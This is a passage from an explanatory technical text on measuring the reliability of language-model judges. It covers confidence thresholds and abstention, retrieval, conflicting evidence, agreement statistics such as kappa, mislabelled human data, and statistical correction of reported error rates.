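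SCOPE makes a weaker guarantee, that the error rate stays within α on average over possible calibration sets. For α = 0.1, each accepted verdict on the calibration items adds 0.9 to a sum if it is wrong and subtracts 0.1 if it is correct, and the total must be −1 or less. Ten correct verdicts with no errors are enough, compared with 29 for the stricter test above. Five errors in 100 accepted verdicts give −5 and pass, although they failed the stricter test. The weaker guarantee therefore allows more coverage, but a particular user may get a threshold whose error rate exceeds α.

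### Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain

A judge may be unsure because it lacks information that a search could supply. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have judges decide whether answers to factual questions are correct, without a reference answer. If the probabilities of "True" and "False" are too close, the system searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results. The judge then answers again, and a second threshold determines whether the new verdict counts. The prompt asks for the decision before the explanation so that the label's probability doesn't merely reflect a conclusion the judge has already written.

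The researchers chose both thresholds together on 1,000 labelled items per collection, using the Clopper–Pearson bound with δ = 0.05. Their proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but in practice they searched many pairs for the one with the most coverage. A stricter version corrects for the search by dividing δ by the number of pairs. These are the coverages with Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the writer of the answers:

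| Permitted error rate | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, strict | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 15% | 91% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 30% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 72% |

HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, is much harder to cover. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items. Average error rates stayed within the limit even without the correction, for example 18 percent on HotpotQA with a limit of 20 percent. But the guarantee applies to each calibration, and the average doesn't show how often a single split exceeded the limit.

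The "correct" labels also came mostly from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with a reference. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with that model, and limits real errors only to the extent that its labels are right.

With a 20 percent limit, the full system covered 74 percent of HotpotQA, compared with 5 percent for the judge without retrieval. Much of this gain apparently came from the changed prompt, since the second prompt reached 57 percent even with the space for search results left empty. This weakens the paper's explanation, which credits the retrieved evidence. Retrieval did raise the judge's accuracy on HotpotQA from 58 to 76 percent before any withholding.

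Search results change over time, which could invalidate the thresholds. About three months later, the researchers repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA and applied the old thresholds. Many of the pages were different, but average error rates stayed within the limits.

A consistency judge can't use web search in the same way, because only the given source counts. The equivalent step would be to search a long source for more passages about the claim.

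### Confident about one side

Chow's derivation assumes that either "true" or "false" is right. When the evidence conflicts, both may be wrong. Let q be the probability that neither label is right, and s the probability of "true" if one of them is. The probability of error is then

1 − (1 − q) × max(s, 1 − s)

If s is 0.96, the error probability is 4 percent when q is zero and 52 percent when q is 0.5. A confidence score based on s alone is 0.96 in both cases.

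Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, asked Qwen3-8B whether exercise can lower cholesterol and supplied two web pages that disagreed. The model gave "YES" a probability of almost 1 when the correct page came first and almost 0 when it came second. Across six small open-weight models, reversing the order of the pages changed 11.4 to 25.2 percent of the answers to such questions.

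The older panel of three judges in *Cherry-pick Override* was also confident when it wrongly chose a side. Its average confidence was 0.902 on those claims and 0.933 on the one-sided claims it judged correctly, a gap too small for a threshold to separate the two groups well.

A natural reply is to add a separate check for conflict, in effect an estimate of q. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into parts and marked whether the evidence on each part was mixed. If any part was, the system changed "supported" or "refuted" to "conflicting". The published rates convert to these counts:

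| Filter | Sides wrongly chosen, 150 conflicting claims | Correct verdicts, 100 one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 78 |
| Confidence of at least 0.90 | 16 | 65 |
| No side if any judge answers "conflicting" | 15 | 67 |
| Conflict check | 15 | 65 |
| Conflict check and confidence of at least 0.85 | 13 | 64 |
| Conflict check and confidence of at least 0.90 | 9 | 56 |

On its own, the check did about as well as the confidence threshold. It caught 13 of the 28 errors but wrongly flagged 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. Withholding the verdict whenever a judge on the panel dissented worked equally well. At exactly equal coverage, the combined filter had a higher error rate than confidence alone at one coverage level (22.0 against 20.7 percent) and a lower one at another.

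The check added information about which verdicts were risky. Confidence alone had an AUC of 0.694 for finding the claims labelled "conflicting" among the judges' one-sided verdicts, compared with 0.718 for the conflict signals and 0.780 for both together. A related measure also showed a statistically significant improvement. The sample was too small to show that adding the check produces a better threshold.

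Han and colleagues report larger gains from a detector that lowers the score of risky answers. With both pages present and the wrong one first, accuracy on accepted answers was on average 3.6 points higher than with confidence alone at 75 percent coverage, and 14.4 points higher at 25 percent. But they trained the detector to recognise confident errors, using labelled answers from the same arrangement of pages. It helped even more when the model saw only the wrong page, where the evidence contained no conflict. A version trained on drops in confidence instead of labelled errors was worse at finding errors than plain confidence, with an AUC of 0.581 compared with 0.655. These results support training an error detector on labelled answers from the same setting more than they support a general check for conflict.

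Newer judges may make better checkers. When asked about conflict in a new conversation, as the previous section described, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised about two thirds of the conflicts it had overridden, but wrongly reported a conflict for 7.5 percent of the claims it had judged correctly. *Cherry-pick Override* used this question to explain the errors, not to filter verdicts, and more than half of its claims were conflicting. If only 20 of 1,000 claims were conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra would, at the same rates, wrongly choose a side on about 6 of them. The check would catch 4 of these errors but withhold about 59 correct verdicts on the other claims. Under Chow's rule, the check is worth using only if a missing verdict is less than about a fifteenth as harmful as a wrong one.

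## How well judges agree with human raters

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from comparing a judge's verdicts with labels that people gave to the same items. The simplest such measure is percent agreement, the share of items that the judge and the human raters labeled the same way. Like plain accuracy, it can overrate a judge that always answers "consistent", which scores 80 percent if people call 80 percent of the claims consistent.

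Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products gives pₑ. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The judge that always answers "consistent" has a pₑ of 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80, which equals its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

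Krippendorff's alpha, which Haldar and Hockenmaier used for repeated runs, works with more than two raters and with items that some raters skipped. It calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all raters, so with two raters it is usually close to kappa. Unlike both, balanced accuracy treats the human labels as correct.

### An example with undecided verdicts

None of these measures determines what to do with a judge's undecided verdicts. Suppose people label 200 claims as consistent or inconsistent, and the judge may also answer "undecided" (invented numbers):

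| Human label | Judge: consistent | Judge: inconsistent | Judge: undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 150 | 4 | 6 | 160 |
| Inconsistent | 14 | 18 | 8 | 40 |

The 14 undecided verdicts can be treated in four ways:

| Treatment | Percent agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 168/186 = 90.3% | 0.61 | 76.8% |
| Count them as inconsistent | 176/200 = 88.0% | 0.61 | 79.4% |
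| Count them as consistent | 174/200 = 87.0% | 0.51 | 71.3% |
| Keep them as a separate label | 168/200 = 84.0% | 0.50 | 69.4% |

In the second row, for example, the judge labels 164 claims consistent and 36 inconsistent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.692, and kappa is (0.880 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692) = 0.61. Alpha is within 0.01 of kappa in every row.

Dropping the judge's "cannot decide" verdicts gives the highest percent agreement, but that figure covers only 93 percent of the claims. Counting them as inconsistent gives the highest balanced accuracy, because the judge was undecided on a fifth of the inconsistent claims but less than 4 percent of the consistent ones. Kappa is the same for both treatments. Treating "cannot decide" as a separate label gives the lowest figures, because the human raters didn't have that option and all 14 undecided verdicts therefore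 count as disagreements.

Two studies could therefore report 90.3 and 84.0 percent for the same verdicts from the same judge. Publishing the six counts lets readers calculate any of these figures themselves.

### Judges with a reference answer

Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, had three judges decide whether answers to open questions were true, given a reference answer. The judges, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B, are all now out of date. Three models answered 100 questions from each of three collections, and three graduate students labelled the same answers as the judges. Kappa with the students' majority label ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 for single judges and from 0.72 to 0.96 for the judges' majority vote. The vote beat the best single judge in five of the nine combinations of collection and answering model, tied with it in two and did worse in two.

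Kappa can be very unstable when nearly all items have the same label, because chance agreement is then so high that each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. On HotpotQA, the students accepted 96 of Llama's 100 answers and the judges' vote accepted 95. The reported kappa of 0.88 corresponds to a single disagreement, and with three it would have been 0.65. On TruthfulQA, where the students accepted only 60 of Mistral's 100 answers, ten disagreements still left a kappa of 0.79.

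Badshah and Sajjad also varied the format of the judges' verdicts on Mistral's TruthfulQA answers. The three judges' kappas were 0.72, 0.68 and 0.77 when the prompt asked for a verdict with a brief explanation, and 0.71, 0.69 and 0.71 when it allowed only "True" or "False". They fell to 0.66, 0.58 and 0.66 when the prompt asked for a verdict but didn't forbid other text. With only 100 answers, a kappa near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, so these differences could be due to chance.

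### Judges with a source text

Agreement tends to be lower when the judge has to check a summary against an article. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on FaithBench, a collection of 75 news and encyclopedia passages with ten summaries each. FaithBench's makers had picked passages on which earlier detection methods often disagreed. Among judges given no examples, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with a balanced accuracy of 68.8 percent.

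The researchers then built FaithJudge, a prompt that also includes the other nine summaries of the same passage, with the errors that people had marked in them. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0 percent and its macro F1 to 82.1 percent. Votes that combined several models reached only 80.2 to 80.7 percent. FaithJudge works only for passages whose summaries people have already annotated, so it suits a leaderboard that reuses the same passages but not a company that checks new documents every day.

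The 84.0 percent also leaves out a fifth of the summaries. The annotators had labelled 84 summaries "benign", meaning that they add information that is true in the world but missing from the passage, and 67 "questionable". Tamber and colleagues excluded both groups from the score but published FaithJudge's verdicts on them:

| Human label | Judged consistent | Judged inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
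| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted (contradicted or unsupported) | 74 | 322 |

The first and last rows show 83.1 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.64. Under the strict definition of factual consistency, the benign summaries are inconsistent, and including them lowers balanced accuracy to 80.4 percent. The original benchmark grouped the benign summaries as consistent and the questionable ones as inconsistent, and with that grouping balanced accuracy falls to 78.2 percent. Including the doubtful items can thus lower a judge's score by about 6 points.

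Accuracy varies even more with the choice of collection. With one fixed prompt and no examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy was 83.2 percent on summaries from RAGTruth and 63.3 percent on FaithBench. The newest systems' average of about 80 percent on LLM-AggreFact combines results from 11 datasets, and a user's own texts may resemble only one of them.

#### Judges with equal scores

Two judges with similar balanced accuracy can still flag different claims. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five judges on the validation part of LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 datasets. GPT-4 Turbo had an average balanced accuracy of 76.2 percent, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a version of MiniCheck, had 77.4. Among the claims that at least one of these two judges flagged as unsupported, the share that both flagged was below 50 percent on five datasets and below 65 percent on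 nine. A developer looking for typical errors in a writing model would therefore study quite different examples depending on the judge.

Judges with the same balanced accuracy can also give very different estimates of how often a model makes unsupported claims. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and flagged 53 percent of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. If 20 percent of a model's claims were unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would flag 36 percent of all the claims at these rates (0.80 × 0.32 + 0.20 × 0.53), while a judge with exactly reversed figures would flag 51 percent.

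Godbole and Jia found such a gap in practice on a set of summaries of media interviews. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while a small MiniCheck model with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points. The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when the researchers scored whole summaries, which count as unsupported if any sentence is. A judge has several chances to make a mistake in each summary, and a single false alarm marks the whole summary as unsupported.

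Comparisons between writing models were more reliable, but not by much. For pairs of models, the researchers checked whether a judge's verdicts and the human labels agreed on whether the error rates differed by a statistically significant amount. On average, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26 percent of the pairs and MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20 percent. These mistakes were all missed or spurious differences. When people found one model significantly better, no judge found the other significantly better. The test was weak, though, because most pairs of models were too similar for the human labels to show a significant difference.

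The judges often accepted unsupported claims when most of the words came from the source, and often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. A model that paraphrases more could therefore get a worse score without making more errors.

### Raw agreement and kappa in pairwise tasks

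The largest recent comparison of judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), uses pairs of answers instead of claims and sources. It tested 21 general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons by human experts, the judges matched 79 to 85 percent of the human choices, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. On a 100-point scale, every judge's kappa was at least 33.8 points below its percent agreement.

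Norman and colleagues attribute this gap between percent agreement and kappa to chance agreement. If the three labels (first answer, second answer and tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.775. They report a kappa of about 0.48 at that level of agreement, so the correction for chance can't explain the whole gap.

Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people prefer the first answer in 40 pairs, prefer the second in 40, and call 20 ties. The judge never calls a tie, picks the first answer half the time, and matches people on 68 of the 80 decided pairs. On those 80 pairs, agreement is 85 percent and kappa is 0.70. Including the ties lowers agreement to 68 percent and kappa to 0.47. In this example,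 correcting for chance accounts for 15 points of the gap between agreement and kappa, and the treatment of ties accounts for 23.

The results on RewardBench fit this explanation. The benchmark has 2,981 pairs, each with one correct choice and no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct choice in 95.6 percent of them. If the two labels were equally common, that would give a kappa of about 0.91, which is close to the reported 0.898.

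The ranking of judges also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels depend on which answer is objectively correct. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench were so close that a small change could move a judge several places.

Repeatability did not predict agreement. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.992, the highest in the study. But it also had the strongest bias towards one position, and its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289. All of these results come from judges with their hidden reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum, so they may understate what the models can do.

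### What imperfect human labels hide

Even a perfect judge would disagree with wrong labels. Seo and colleagues found that 6.7 percent of labels were wrong and 9.1 percent of items were ambiguous. At those rates, a perfect judge that matched half of the ambiguous labels would agree with the original labels on about 89 percent of the items. Forcing human raters to choose a label adds to the problem.

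Wrong labels also make good judges look more alike. Let a be a judge's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', the expected agreement is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because the two also agree when both are wrong. With 10 percent wrong labels, a judge that is 95 percent accurate would have an agreement of 86 percent, and one that is 85 percent accurate would have 78 percent. A real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. If a judge tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, its agreement can instead be higher than its accuracy.

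Agreement among human raters roughly limits how much agreement a judge can show with them. In the German medical study by Philipp and colleagues, judges reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians, compared with 0.709 among the physicians themselves, so those labels left little room to detect a better judge.

#### Relabelling the conflicts

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked who was right when models and human labels conflicted. They took 160 items from each of four datasets in the TRUE benchmark and had four language models judge them with four different prompts. The averaged label probabilities gave one verdict per item. When it conflicted with the original label, two of the researchers judged the item independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed their disagreements. The published percentages convert to these counts:

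| Dataset | Type of text | Conflicts | Experts sided with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 (43%) |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 55 | 34 (62%) |
| VitaminC | Claims about Wikipedia | 28 | 13 (46%) |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 (28%) |

In 84 of the 182 cases where the models' judgments conflicted with the original labels, the experts judged the models correct. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the experts also judged the text consistent. When the models' confidence was above 95 percent, more than two thirds of the conflicting labels were wrong.

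Some of these conflicts probably came from ambiguous items rather than clear mistakes. Before their discussion, the two experts agreed on only 75.7 percent of the items they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.49. The review by Seo and colleagues allowed a third category, ambiguous, and nearly half of the conflicts fell into it.

The corrected labels changed both the scores and the ranking. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 percent. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a smaller model that Nahum and colleagues had trained on other items with the original labels, fell from 76 to 73 percent. Its rank by AUC fell from second to eighth among nine models. DeBERTa had presumably learned some of the annotators' habits, which raised its scores under the original labels.

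The method favours the models that chose the items for review. The experts saw only items where the models' joint verdict conflicted with the original label, so every corrected label moved towards that verdict. With the corrected labels, the joint verdict's accuracy rose from 72 to 85 percent, but any mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators still count as correct. Reviewing a random sample of the items on which the models and annotators agreed would have shown how common such mistakes are.

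Agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. Nahum and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The workers' kappa with one another was 0.07, barely above chance, while the kappa among GPT-4's verdicts under the four prompts was 0.71. The workers had minimal qualifications, so trained annotators would probably have done better.

### Correcting a reported rate

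A judge's errors also distort the inconsistency rate that it reports for a writing model. Sensitivity is the share of inconsistent claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of consistent claims that it accepts. Let π be the true share of inconsistent claims. The judge then flags a share

q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

which includes correct flags and false alarms. Solving for π gives

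π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 20 percent of 1,000 claims, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The estimated share of inconsistent claims is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or 14.3 percent. That is about 143 claims, of which the judge correctly flags 114. It also flags 86 of the 857 consistent claims, for a total of 200.

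This judge overestimates the share of inconsistent claims when the true share is below a third and underestimates it when the true share is above a third. At exactly a third, its misses and false alarms cancel out.

The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If the judge has the same error rates on two writing models, the measured difference between their inconsistency rates is J times the true difference, and their order stays the same. With a balanced accuracy of 80 percent, J is 0.60, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.

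#### Undecided verdicts in the correction

The same formula recovers the true rate whether undecided verdicts count as inconsistent or consistent, but dropping them can change the result. In the earlier table, 40 of the 200 claims, or 20 percent, are inconsistent. If undecided verdicts count as inconsistent, the judge flags 18 percent of claims with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.9375, and the formula gives 20 percent. If they count as consistent, the judge flags 11 percent with a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.975, and the formula again gives 20 percent. Dropping them gives 17.2 percent, which is the true rate only among the claims the judge decided.

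The match is exact because the error rates and the flagged share come from the same claims. On new claims, the correction works only if researchers treat undecided and unreadable outputs the same way they did when measuring the error rates.

#### Why the correction can fail

The formula requires accurate error rates, which in turn require enough human labels. Suppose the specificity of 0.90 comes from 160 consistent claims and the sensitivity of 0.80 from 40 inconsistent ones. The estimate of 14.3 percent then has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from specificity. The estimate would be 20 percent if specificity were 0.95, 7.7 percent if it were 0.85, and negative if it were below 0.80.

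The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. If they aren't, the corrected figure estimates the share of claims that the annotators would have called inconsistent, including by mistake.

The hardest condition to meet is that the judge has the same error rates on the new claims as on the labelled ones. Godbole and Jia tested this with texts from six writing models in RAGTruth. They measured MiniCheck-7B's error rates on the texts of one model, used them to correct the reported rates of the other five, and repeated this for each model. The table shows the average distance from the rate in the human labels, in percentage points:

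| Type of text | No correction | With the formula | With a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse for three of the four types of text. The results were worst when the labelled texts came from GPT-3.5, the model with the fewest errors. Its texts contained too few unsupported claims to measure how often the judge caught them. With those labels, the corrected rates for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were off by 65.6 points on average. Even with plenty of labels, judges that react to copied wording could have different error rates on different models' texts.

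The tuned threshold worked better. The researchers adjusted the score above which MiniCheck-7B calls a claim supported until the error rate it reported for the labelled model was as close as possible to the human one. They then kept that threshold for the other models. Tuning for the highest balanced accuracy in sorting claims instead gave poor estimates of the error rate, increasing the average error to between 10 and 20 points.

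A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of the claims the judge is scoring. Prediction-powered inference, which *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* uses for comparison, takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled claims and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on the labelled ones. If the judge flags 20 percent of the unlabelled claims, and in a random sample of 100 the judge flags 21 claims and people flag 15, the estimate is 20 − 6 = 14 percent. This method is valid whatever pattern the judge's mistakes follow.

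But a bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. In the study's simulation, 50 of 500 items had labels. When J was 0.75, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points with the judge and 6.8 with the labels alone. When J was 0.20, the typical error was 8.9 points with the judge and 6.5 with the labels alone.

### Estimating error rates from repeated verdicts

Researchers can sometimes estimate a judge's error rates without human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* does this with a latent-class model, which treats the true label of each item as unknown and infers it from repeated verdicts. The study had seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts. The study used human labels only to check the results.

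Let θ be the share of answers that are really correct, ε₀ the probability that the judge accepts an incorrect answer, and ε₁ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If an answer gets N verdicts, the simplest version of the model gives the number of acceptances, k, the distribution

P(k) = θ × Bin(k; N, 1 − ε₁) + (1 − θ) × Bin(k; N, ε₀)

where Bin(k; N, p) is the probability of k successes in N independent trials with success probability p. If most answers get either about nine acceptances out of ten or about one, the model infers two groups. Their sizes give an estimate of θ, and the occasional dissenting verdicts give the error rates.

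The simple model assumes that a judge's errors on the same item are independent, but a judge often repeats the same misreading in every run. Under this assumption, ten identical verdicts count as strong evidence that the judge is right. The model underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset.

The study measured this dependence by ρ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, among items with the same true label. The effective number of independent verdicts is

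N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

On the main dataset of 150 answers, the correlation between runs, ρ, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The limit for any number of runs is 1/ρ independent verdicts, or about two when ρ is 0.50. A majority vote therefore helps little when ρ is high. In a simulation where 30 percent of the items were positive, using a single verdict per item gave an average estimate of about 38 percent positive. Using the majority of ten verdicts gave about the same estimate when ρ was 0.90.

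The improved model gives each item its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and estimates ρ along with the other quantities. In general, it needs at least five verdicts per item to estimate these quantities separately. On the main dataset, its 95 percent intervals for the error rate ε₀ contained the value from the human labels in 90 percent of the settings, while the simple model's intervals never did. But the improved model's intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they often gave little information about the error rate.

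How well it estimated the share of correct answers depended on J:

| Youden's J | Settings | Average error in the estimated share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |

Without labels, the model also depends on the assumption that J is positive. A judge that is usually wrong produces the same pattern of verdicts as one that is usually right about the opposite labels, and distinguishing the two takes a few human labels, not more runs. When the researchers supplied the true labels for 10 percent of the items, the average error in the settings with a positive J fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points. They had chosen those items so that the proportion of correct answers matched that of the whole set, which a random sample would match less precisely. The labels did not improve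 the model's classification of individual answers as correct or incorrect.

The study dropped the 5.8 percent of verdicts that it could not parse, then excluded an item from any setting where it had fewer than three verdicts left. This removed 204 of the 5,250 item-setting combinations. Most of the unparsable verdicts came from the smallest judge, Gemma 3 1B. When the prompt also asked this judge to rate each item's difficulty, only 131 of the 250 items remained. If the remaining items are easier than the excluded ones, or contain a different share of correct answers, the estimates describe only the remaining items.

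As with single verdicts, dropping failures is safe only if they are unrelated to the true label. The same condition would apply to "cannot decide" verdicts, which would also have to be dropped because the model has only two outcomes. An item with four acceptances and six undecided verdicts would then count as four acceptances out of four, as if the judge had accepted it every time.
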